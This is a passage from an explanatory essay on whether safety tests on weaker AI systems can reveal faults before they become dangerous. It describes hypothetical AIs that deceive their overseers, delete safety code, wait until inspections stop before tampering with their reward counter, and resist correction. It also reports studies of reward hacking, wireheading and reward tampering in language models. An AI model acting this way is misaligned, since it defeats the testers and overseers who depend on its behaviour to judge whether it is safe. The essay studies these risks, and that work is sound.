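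A safety mechanism may also work only while the system is too weak to think about it. Arbital gives the example of a block of code that detects dangerous lines of thought, suspends the AI and lets the programmers edit its goals. The code works throughout development, and the programmers come to trust it. A more advanced version of the AI then works out that the code can only hinder its current goals, and deletes it.

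*The Problem* (2025) gives an example of a context change in humans. The essay was written mainly by Rob Bensinger for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that is very pessimistic about advanced AI. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to nourishing food, because that was most of what they could find. When food companies learned to make sweets and crisps, the same taste started to lead people to those. This supports the claim that a preference that leads to good choices can lead to bad ones when more options become available. But people did notice the problem, and many of them manage to eat fairly well in spite of it.

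### Revving into the red

A system might also go wrong simply because it does more computation, which can make some part of it behave in ways it never did during development. Yudkowsky uses "revving into the red" for cases where this happens even though the system has no useful new option and isn't deceiving anyone.

One of his examples is an AI that judges theories about the world by their simplicity, so that each extra binary digit needed to describe a theory halves its probability. At first it considers only ordinary theories, but later it starts to consider strange ones in which the stakes are enormous. Suppose a stranger promises the care-home machine a quadrillion smiles if it hands over the residents' savings. If the machine gives this a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the promise is worth 1,000 expected smiles, far more than a day of jokes would produce. A few more digits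 can describe a far larger promise, so the size of the promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily lead a machine to correct a bad rule for weighing tiny chances of huge rewards. How much weight they deserve isn't a purely factual question, and a machine that judges its present rule by that same rule may find no fault with it.

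Most of Yudkowsky's examples of this kind assume designs, such as an explicit simplicity rule, that language models don't have. The examples are weak evidence that any particular system will fail, but they suggest that a tester can't rule out context changes by checking a short list of new options.

Yudkowsky also mentions more mundane ways testing could fail. The project that is moving fastest may be the least careful. A confined AI can affect the outside world through the people watching it. It might also turn out that no system anyone knows how to build passes the tests, which he compares with trying to write a sorting program by generating random code and keeping whatever sorts correctly. After enough failures, somebody lowers the standard for passing the tests.

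### The treacherous turn

In the cases so far, the early system has nothing to hide. In Yudkowsky's fable, this changes when the AI learns about heroin. It remembers what happened after the tickling, so it predicts that the programmers would edit its goals again if they knew what it was considering. It also calculates that it will produce far more of what it counts as happiness if its future self still wants to hand out heroin. So for now it hands out none and behaves however it thinks will most reassure the programmers. Eventually it converts every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers, which run whatever counts as happiness under its goal and needs the least computing power, even though nobody is there to feel that happiness.

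In the semi-formal statement, only one sign changes:

E_Q1[V | π₁] > 0

E_P1[V | π₁] < 0

E_P2[V | π₂] < 0.

The programmers still expect the early policy to turn out well, but the system now knows that it won't. A longer version separates the value to people up to the later time, V_2, from the value over the whole future, V_∞. The system expects V_2 to be positive and V_∞ to be negative. It therefore expects to do people real good for as long as the test lasts, so the testers will have nothing bad to observe.

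The care-home machine illustrates why a system might wait before tampering. Suppose it can already reach its counter, but engineers inspect the counter every evening and would repair and lock it at the first sign of tampering. If the machine feeds in false images today, it gets 1,000 smiles, loses access and goes back to telling jokes, for a total of 4,640 smiles over the year. If it instead tells jokes for 100 days until the inspections stop, then uses false images for the other 265, it gets 266,000. Even if it estimates only a 1% chance that the inspections will stop on day 100, it waits, because waiting gives it about 6,270 smiles on average, compared with 4,640 for tampering today.

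For those 100 days, its record is identical to that of a machine that can't reach the counter. But waiting makes sense only if the machine's goal extends beyond the test and it understands the inspectors well enough to predict them. It also has to behave well the whole time. A machine that cares only about the number of smiles by this evening will take the 1,000 at once, and the engineers will catch it.

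Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks a system with bad aims is more likely to give them away through clumsy early behaviour, before it has learned to conceal them. Some people call this a "sordid stumble". The reference article *Treacherous Turn* gives this view some support, since lies quickly become complicated to maintain. According to the article, the likelihood of an early stumble also depends partly on how much easier it is to train a system to be capable than to give it the right goals. Many tasks reward general capability, but few reward having exactly the goals a human has, which makes an early stumble less likely.

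### When smarter looks safer

The strategic version of the argument is best known from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a future in which AI gradually takes over the running of trains, cars and military drones. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the machines made errors of judgement, and the accidents become rarer as engineers build smarter machines. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and they have plenty of data to support this.

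Then a team starts to make progress on general machine intelligence. The researchers test their system carefully in a closed environment, and it behaves better and better as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects is in a weak position, because earlier alarms have proved false, whole industries depend on the technology, the researchers have waited decades for this moment, and the latest test results are excellent. The team releases the system, and catastrophe follows.

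The safety trend in this story misleads people because it is real. A smarter machine makes fewer mistakes, so it does less harm by mistake. But a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal does no harm by pursuing it until it is strong enough to get away with it. An engineer who plotted total harm against intelligence would therefore see a line falling towards zero right up to what Bostrom calls the pivot point. The story shows how a real trend could end badly, but it isn't evidence that this one will, because Bostrom stipulates that the system's goals are wrong.

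Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might not care whether it survives if it expects the programmers to replace it with another that has similar goals. It might then choose to malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way. The engineers would think they had learned something important from the failure and trust the next system too much. If that is possible, even a fault that designers catch and study may not be a useful warning. But the theory is harder to test if both good behaviour and failure can count as evidence for it.

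Bostrom also describes a case that doesn't require deceit. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way to do this is to be useful, charming and profitable. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If nobody can stop it by then, it acts immediately. Yudkowsky would class this as "more options, more problems", and reserves the term "treacherous turn" for a system that hides its intentions.

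### Why cars are easier to test

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his website Cold Takes, argues in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that the common comparison between AI safety tests and car safety tests fails. A crash test is a fairly good guide to a real crash, and a steering fault will probably appear on a quiet road before anyone drives the car in traffic. If a fault does get through, it usually causes a handful of accidents, followed by a recall. Karnofsky wishes AI safety research worked like this, and gives four reasons why it may not.

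He calls one of them the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals were caught doping, and investigators concluded only years later that he had been doping throughout his career. Likewise, if developers retrain an AI and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become better at hiding its deception rather than more honest. It may also have learned to deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught. Karnofsky notes that this last result could be useful if developers could audit the system in many real situations, since it would then have to behave honestly most of the time.

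Karnofsky worries that developers can observe an AI only while they are able to modify it or switch it off, so they can't cleanly test what it would do if they lost that ability. King Lear had a similar problem. He gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him, and discovered what they thought of him only once he had no power over them. Karnofsky cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars carried software that recognised an official test and cut their pollution only while it lasted. Someone had to write that software on purpose, whereas a capable AI might learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it.

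Karnofsky's third comparison is with medical researchers who have only mice to study. If today's systems are too weak to deceive anyone, researchers can't learn much from them about preventing deception. This objection was stronger when he made it, because researchers have since observed some deception in leading models, as even Narayanan and Kapoor accept. As a partial remedy, Karnofsky suggested deliberately training weak systems to have the faults that people fear in stronger ones.

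The last comparison is to first contact with extraterrestrials. An AI far beyond human ability might coordinate with copies of itself or reason with concepts that people couldn't follow, and methods that worked on human-like systems could then fail without anyone noticing. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone should be very confident about this either way.

He also borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child makes up. Some applicants want to help, some want to keep the child happy in the short term, and some want to take the money. All of them might do well in the trial. Those who only want to please may have no hidden plan, which makes them a good match for the care-home machine during its months of telling jokes.

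### The first critical try

*The Problem* makes the broadest version of the argument. Bensinger and his colleagues claim that many of the difficulties with superintelligent AI don't arise in systems weak enough to be safe. Developers would therefore have to solve them on the first attempt that matters, with no chance to learn from mistakes. They argue that watching an AI in a test environment is like giving someone power in a board game to find out whether he would abuse real power. Behaving well until a chance comes along is a strategy so obvious that even fairly unintelligent people use it. They conclude that nobody should build such a system for now. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% if governments don't act.

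Critics replied in the comments that the essay relies on very fast progress. One passage claims that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this had not been true of chess, Go, mathematics or writing code, and a defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI systems, thought the exaggeration affected the argument, because if AIs stay at roughly human level for several years, people will have time to see what is happening and study how these systems go wrong, and could also use the AIs for safety research. He still puts the probability of an AI takeover at about 35%.

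Yudkowsky answered with a story about a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. However much the citizens learn from the young dragon, they have to apply those lessons correctly to an adult they have never faced. In the story, this holds whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, and even if the city raises a hundred dragons. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post whose title uses slang for a sudden leap in AI ability, objects that the story assumes the break between weak and strong systems that it is supposed to explain.

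Shlegeris accepted that the citizens can't avoid all risk, but he objected to Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that their lessons will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody tested it there. He argued that the danger depends on the gap between the level of ability at which an AI starts to plot against people and the level at which its plot could succeed. If plotting starts much earlier, engineers will see failed attempts and can practise preventing them. If it starts much later, they could already have used the help of very capable systems that were not plotting. The danger is greatest if the two levels are close together, and Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect that. Individual humans, for example, are clever enough to plot but can't overpower humanity. He admitted that his arguments were not very robust.

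This reply addresses treacherous turns, but the care-home machine never plots. If people can still switch it off when it first learns to reach its counter, a nurse will notice that the jokes have stopped, and the company will have a broken product and a bad test report. A context change of this kind leads to catastrophe only if the system gains the power to resist correction at about the same time as the harmful option, or before anyone notices the harm.

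Yudkowsky expects failure because many things would change at once. In his example, two dozen things differ between the systems people can safely test and the first one that could defeat them. Careful engineers see early signs of twelve, correctly imagine another six, and miss the last six, which break a third of the solutions they had tested. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, two characters have the same dispute. Simplicia observes that engineers on land build machines that work in aircraft and submarines, and Doomimir asks whether those machines would also work inside the sun.

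If each of eighteen solutions has an independent two-in-three chance of surviving, the chance that all of them survive is less than one in a thousand. The figures are invented, and Shlegeris doubts that so much would change at once, since machine learning doesn't normally progress in such abrupt jumps. Another commenter objected that a sensible design wouldn't need every solution to work. If each of the eighteen problems had three independent safeguards, each with the same two-in-three chance of surviving, the chance that every problem still had at least one working safeguard would be about 51%. That figure also assumes independence, and three safeguards on the smile counter might all depend on the machine not understanding its own wiring.

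## Whether warning signs appear before the dangerous behaviour

Engineers can learn about a fault from a weak AI only if the weak AI already has it. Some faulty systems would show the fault early in a clumsy form, while others, like the care-home machine, would pass every early test. A small calculation helps explain why.

### When tampering starts to pay

Suppose the household robot earns 10 points for a day of honest cleaning. If it tapes a photograph over its lens and nobody notices, it earns 100. If somebody notices, it loses 20. Write p for the chance that nobody notices. On average, tampering then earns

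100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

points, which is more than 10 only if p is above 0.25. A robot that always takes the better-paying option will clean honestly whenever p is lower than that. If engineers test it when p is 0.05, again at 0.1 and again at 0.2, they will get three clean results, exactly as they would from a robot that would never tamper at all.

Few real systems choose so precisely. A common way to model an imprecise one is the logistic rule, which puts the chance of tampering at

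1 / (1 + e^(−(120p − 30)/T)).

Here 120p − 30 is how much more tampering earns than honest work, and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. At T = 6, the robot tampers in about 2%, 5% and 27% of the tests in the three sets, respectively. An engineer who ran 100 tests at p = 0.1 would have about a 99% chance of catching the robot tampering at least once.

| Chance that nobody notices (p) | Average points from tampering | Strict maximiser tampers | Noisy robot (T = 6) tampers | Precise robot (T = 1) tampers |
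|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −14 | Never | 2% | Almost never |
| 0.10 | −8 | Never | 5% | Almost never |
| 0.20 | 4 | Never | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.30 | 16 | Always | 73% | 99.8% |

Engineers therefore get plenty of warning from clumsy agents but hardly any from precise ones. The most misleading case is a robot that becomes more precise as it becomes more capable. If its temperature falls from 6 to 1 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the share of tests that show tampering will fall from about one in 20 to about one in 400. Engineers may well conclude that their repairs have worked, but at p = 0.3 the robot will tamper almost every time.

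Even the strict maximiser gives engineers a chance to catch it, because when it first starts to tamper, just above p = 0.25, somebody will notice nearly three times out of four. If each version of the robot is only slightly more able than the last, most of its first attempts will fail. Shlegeris's hope that engineers will see failed attempts therefore depends on a low threshold and small steps between versions, but not on the system being clumsy.

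If honest work earns the robot h points and getting caught loses it c points, it starts to tamper when its chance of success, p, passes (h + c)/(100 + c). Increasing the penalty from 20 to 800 raises this threshold from 0.25 to 0.9. The robot then behaves well for much longer, but about nine in ten of its attempts succeed once it starts. The threshold also depends on how hard the work is. If the room is so filthy that honest cleaning earns nothing, and the penalty is 20, the robot starts at about 0.17, so the version that passed its tests at 0.2 would now tamper.

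All these payoffs are invented, and the model assumes that the robot estimates p correctly. If a weak robot overestimates p, the error is quite useful to its designers. A robot that thinks its chance is 0.3 when it is really 0.1 will tamper early, and people will catch it nine times out of ten.

### Too dim, then too shrewd

The model also assumes that the robot knows how to tamper and wants the points. In an essay on wireheading in animals and machines, Tomasik (2014) suggests that few systems may meet both conditions. Simple learners aren't intelligent enough to fake their rewards on purpose. They might do it by accident, as animals sometimes find drugs by chance, and his example is a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb forever. Such a robot would achieve little of importance, and its designers would almost certainly notice that it was stuck.

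A more sophisticated system might understand how to wirehead but, like Everitt and Hutter's utility agent, would reject the plan because it judges plans by its current goals. Tomasik compares this to a person who refuses to enter a machine that would make them falsely believe that they, their family and the world were perfectly happy.

Tomasik thinks AIs should guard their goals more carefully than most humans do. If he is right, wireheading could be rare at every level of ability. That would be good news, but engineers would then learn little from a clean wireheading test about whether the goal was a good one, because a shrewd system would protect its goal from corruption even if its designers had got it wrong.

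A system might also pass through a stage between dim and shrewd, when it understands how to fake its reward but still cares mainly about that reward. Only systems at that stage would give a clear warning of deliberate wireheading, and developers could miss the stage if it were short. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves.

### Sudden shifts in larger agents

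Skalse and colleagues' figure of five hacked settings out of nine comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an early attempt to measure how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. Pan and colleagues tested agents in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and in the Atari game Riverraid. The agents learned from flawed stand-in rewards, while the researchers separately recorded the true ones. They made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

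In four of the five hacked settings, the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with large networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

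The small agents had the same flawed reward as the large ones but hadn't found the policy that exploited it. An engineer who tested only small agents would have seen acceptable driving, and would have had little reason, even after graphing their results, to expect larger agents to exploit the reward. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every case of reward hacking.

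The result is less alarming than it sounds for anyone worried about undetected faults, because a car parked on a slip road is easy to notice and these agents weren't hiding anything. The decline in the glucose simulation was also gradual. In Riverraid, a reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible worked quite well, because agents with larger networks flew better and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

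Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward. Their detectors compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked, and flagged large differences. A perfect detector would score 100% and random guessing 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck task but 45% on the COVID task. Another scored 88% on the COVID task but 57% on one of the merging tasks. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so an engineer who didn't know what kind of fault to expect wouldn't know which detector to trust.

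### A decline that engineers can predict

Researchers at OpenAI found a much smoother pattern in language models that same year. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when this training goes too far. Asking people to judge answers would have been expensive, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, to judge 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of the judgements to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

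Let d be the distance between the language model's behaviour and where it started. Formally, it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When they used reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

When they instead generated n answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, it followed

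R(d) = d(α − βd).

In both formulas, α measures how much the model gains at first, and β measures how fast over-optimisation reduces that gain. With the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions for n up to 60,000. The damage from over-optimisation also shrank smoothly as the proxy models grew.

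An engineer with such a curve can see the decline coming and stop near the peak. But someone has to measure the gold score, because the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. In ordinary training there is no gold model, and people can't check every answer.

Gao and colleagues provide limited evidence on whether more capable models over-optimise more. They compared only two sizes of language model, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger one didn't over-optimise more. They also warn that their laws may no longer hold once models can manipulate the proxy on purpose, which theirs could not do.

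Later work has mostly confirmed the smooth curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They also examined how much the amount of preference data matters. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows, which corresponds to d², the improvement grows roughly as

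√min(log M, K).

The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that more data allows only slightly more optimisation. Leaving constants aside, a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a million to double the divergence that the data can support.

One possible reason the curves in these studies were smooth, while Pan and colleagues saw sudden drops, is that a gold score averages over many answers. A model may discover each small exploit suddenly, but if it discovers different ones at different times, the average will fall gradually. The same averaging could hide a rare but serious fault, because a model that tampered once in a thousand answers would barely affect the curve.

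### Small models take an easy opening

None of these systems altered the process that computed its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two fairly small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) an easy way to do something close to that. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, an external score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was used as the reward.

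When the 8-billion-parameter model controlled its own reward on the summaries, it gave itself grades of about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With external scoring, its accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation was largest on summaries, where grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92, and much smaller on film reviews, where they exceeded it by about 0.20.

Even when the grade had no effect on the reward, models overrated their summaries by about 0.55. So only about 0.37 of the inflation came from control over the reward, and an engineer who saw only high grades couldn't tell wireheading from ordinary overconfidence. The 7-billion-parameter model still got about 75% of arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades, which weakens the argument that a system that rewards itself will stop doing its task.

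Africa and Ting prove a small theorem that explains the incentive to fake. If faking always earns the maximum reward of 1, and an honest action earns at most r, then faking is better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent cares about the future. This is equivalent to setting p to 1 and the cost of failure to 0 in the model of the household robot. The experiment therefore suggests that testers can get a warning from a weak system if they make tampering easy enough. It is much weaker evidence about a system that has to work out how to tamper, or that expects a penalty.

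In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether minor cheating leads to reward tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, the first by flattery, and then gave it access to the code that set its reward. The model tampered with the code in fewer than 1% of trials. When they retrained it to stop gaming the early tasks, it tampered less often but still did so sometimes.

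A rare fault counts as a warning sign, but testers can easily miss it. If a model tampers once in a thousand trials, a team that runs 100 trials has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The team would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in AI and rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". They mean that evidence exists but comes from studies with serious limitations, not that the risk is small. They accept that simple gaming can generalise to reward tampering and survive standard remedies. But the rates were low, and the studies didn't establish that tampering would emerge in natural conditions.

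The tendency to hack may also be present before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that what a model picked up earlier can grow into severe hacking, even if the model is otherwise weak. This supports the optimists on one point, since a model needn't be very capable to have the fault.

### Whether abler models cheat less

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that hacking gets worse as systems improve, but some newer studies of language models have found the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. It compares their programs' scores on tests the agents can see with their scores on hidden tests. The gap between the two was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. Every model scored so high on the visible tests that those scores couldn't separate good programs from bad.

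Skill may explain part of this trend. A weak model may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because it can't build a complete program, whether or not it is trying to exploit the tests. So a smaller gap means better software, but the model may be just as willing to cheat.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less hacking in larger models, but greater size did not make up for a poor reward design. A model with 32 billion parameters still hacked 11.9% of the time with clean data and the better of two reward designs. With the worse design, the reward still favoured the wrong behaviour at that size.

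Models also seem more likely to cheat when a task is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat. In most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. When a model could remember earlier games, it tended to cheat again once it had started.

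The threshold model predicts this, since a model gains less from honesty when the work is harder. It also suggests how both trends could be true. A stronger model finds a given task easier, so it has less reason to cheat, but people give stronger models harder tasks. A developer who tests this year's model on last year's tasks may therefore see less hacking, only for it to return when customers give the model harder work.

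### Forecasts from small training runs

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's *SimHack* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that small systems can show warning signs of problems in larger ones. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, and left loopholes in the grading. Across 325 training runs, they recorded when hacking took over, defined as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks.

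The rate at which a model hacked before this training poorly predicted when hacking would take over. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach that point, while others that hardly hacked at all found the loophole and soon relied on it. The training set-up affected the outcome, and so did chance, since repeated runs with the same set-up gave different results. A tester who measured only the initial rate could easily have judged the wrong model safe.

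But complete runs with a small model were very useful for predicting when a larger one would start hacking. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that gives each programming problem three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each step, it draws a sample of attempts and adjusts the probabilities using patterns learned from real runs. They fitted it to ten runs with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight unfamiliar set-ups with the 4-billion one. Its estimates of the typical onset were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up, which were less accurate because chance has a large effect on so few runs.

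Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose the order in which models saw the problems, and found orders that let training continue for 96.6% longer before hacking took over. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

This is encouraging for people who expect weak systems to show warning signs, but the larger model was less than seven times the size of the smaller one and worked on problems from the same pool. The researchers also knew about the loopholes and had programs that could detect their use. A simulator fitted to small models can't predict a hack that no small model has discovered, such as the use of parked cars in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

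### Whether sudden abilities are real

Researchers have reported many abilities that seem to be absent from small language models and then appear in large ones. They call this emergence. If it is common, tests on small models will often give no hint of what larger ones can do.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of the dramatic leaps in AI ability are artefacts of scoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, explains that most of the apparent leaps in one large collection of tasks occurred where scoring was multiple-choice or required an exact match. Such scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden leap.

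Suppose a correct answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is q¹⁰. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Counting correct symbols would show steadier improvement. Sparse data can also make gradual improvement look sudden, for example when only five models cover a huge range of sizes.

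Shah and colleagues doubt that this is much comfort, because people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them. For example, if tampering takes ten steps and all of them must work, the robot's chance of success is q¹⁰, where q is the chance that each step works. Raising q from 0.87 to 0.88 raises the chance of success from just under 0.25 to about 0.28, which is enough to make the strict maximiser switch from staying honest to tampering. An engineer who measured each step would have good warning, but only if she already knew which ten steps to measure.

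The scoring argument also doesn't easily explain away the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found. Journey time isn't an all-or-nothing score, and the agents visibly changed from merging to parking. The researchers might have found a more gradual change if they had trained more networks of intermediate sizes.

### How far apart tests can be

Google DeepMind's plan relies on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call *approximate continuity*. It holds that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems and fix any flaws before the next. They can prepare for abilities that might plausibly arrive soon and leave much greater ones for later.

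The assumption allows for some surprises. They must be small enough that a model doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. They must also be rare enough for developers to deal with them at reasonable expense, and confined to narrow abilities, so that the system's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Shah and colleagues think there is fairly strong evidence that AI improves gradually rather than in large jumps. Such jumps have been rare in technologies that many people were working hard to improve. One study they cite extrapolated broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power and was wrong by at most 20 percentage points. Another predicted a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using models trained with a twentieth of its computing power. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to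 over 90% on a single task, and the two they describe both involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more.

This suggests to me that a tenfold increase is too large a step between careful tests. If engineers forecast that the household robot had a 20% chance of getting away with tampering, and that forecast was 20 percentage points too low, the real chance would be 40%, well past the point where the robot starts to tamper.

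The threshold model gives a rough idea of a safer spacing between tests. Suppose engineers want to test the strict maximiser after it has started to tamper but while its attempts are still more likely to fail than to succeed, so that p is between 0.25 and 0.5. If p never more than doubles between tests, at least one test must fall in that range, as when p goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4. If p quadruples each time, it could go from 0.05 to 0.2 to 0.8, and the engineers would miss the range. With the heavier penalty, the robot does not tamper until p reaches 0.9, so no such range exists.

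Smooth growth in ability doesn't guarantee smooth changes in behaviour. A strict maximiser's chance of tampering successfully can rise gradually, and it will still switch abruptly from never tampering to always tampering. Approximately continuous growth in ability helps engineers predict when a system will be capable of something dangerous, but not whether it will then do it.

The assumption also sets no limit on how fast AI improves from month to month. If AI systems take over more of the research, progress could become much faster and still be smooth relative to the amount of research. AI could then improve more and more between tests held at fixed intervals. Suppose some dangerous ability doubles every four months. It would grow by about 19% between monthly tests, but almost threefold between tests six months apart. Testing after each set increase in computing power or research effort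 would be safer than testing by date. Shah and colleagues expect that people will need AI's help with safety work to keep up.

They also describe a jump in abilities that requires no new training. Someone outside the company may find a better way to prompt a released model or connect it to other software, giving many users abilities that nobody has tested for safety. Developers would have to repeat their tests on models they had already released.

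Published evidence is further behind. Uuk and colleagues published their review in October 2026, but it covers systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which they describe as one generation behind the leading models. If ability did double every four months, it would grow about sixteenfold over that delay. Developers can test their own models much sooner, but outsiders who rely on published studies are largely judging systems that have already been replaced.

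## Whether good behaviour in tests shows that a system is sound

Suppose the household robot already tends to tamper with its score before its designers test it. They can still miss this fault if it never affects anything they observe. Their main evidence against a fault is usually a long record of good behaviour, and the strength of that evidence depends on why the robot behaved well.

### What 300 clean trials rule out

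An engineer runs 300 trials, and the robot doesn't tamper in any of them. If it has the same chance p of tampering in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of this clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the robot tampers in no more than about 1% of trials. For other numbers of clean trials, dividing three by the number gives nearly the same answer as the full calculation.

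A limit of 1% isn't very reassuring for a heavily used product. If customers switch the robot on 10,000 times, a rate just under the limit would still produce about 100 cases of tampering. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the engineer would need about 30,000 clean trials.

As with the balls in the barrel, the limit applies only to what the engineer sampled. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the tasks a model meets in real use don't come from a standard set of test questions. If the robot tampers only when nobody is checking, its failure rate during checks is zero, however many trials the engineer runs.

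### Faults that pass every test

Imagine that a developer has a large number of candidate systems. Of these, 90% are sound and pass every test. Another 8% have a fault they do nothing to hide, and fail half of all tests. The remaining 2% have a fault but pass every test anyway. The developer picks one candidate at random and tests it n times. If it passes every time, the chance that it is faulty is

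(0.08 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.02) / (0.90 + 0.08 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.02).

| Tests passed | Sound | Faulty, fails half of all tests | Faulty, passes every test | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 0.01% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 97.8% | Almost none | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Ten passes reduce the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2.18%. A million more passes would not bring it below 0.02/0.92, or about 2.17%.

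The *likelihood ratio* of a test result is how many times more likely a sound system is to produce it than a faulty one. Each time the developer sees that result, she multiplies the odds that the system is sound by this ratio. A sound system is twice as likely to pass a test as one that fails half the time, so ten passes multiply the odds by 1,024. But a faulty system that always passes is as likely to pass as a sound one, so the ratio is 1 and no number of passes changes the odds.

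The developer has still removed almost four fifths of the risk, which is a good result for ten tests. But candidates with faults her tests can't find made up a fifth of the faulty candidates at the start, and make up 99.6% of the faulty ones that survive all ten. The chance that she has picked one of them rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%, because the tests have eliminated other candidates. If hidden faults do far more damage than open ones, the tests have hardly reduced the danger.

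This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the hidden faults never show. If those systems misbehaved once in every 100 tests, 300 clean tests would reduce the chance of a fault to about 0.1%, and 1,000 would reduce it to about one in a million. The conclusion also depends on the starting figure of 2%, and passing tests can't show whether that figure should have been 20%.

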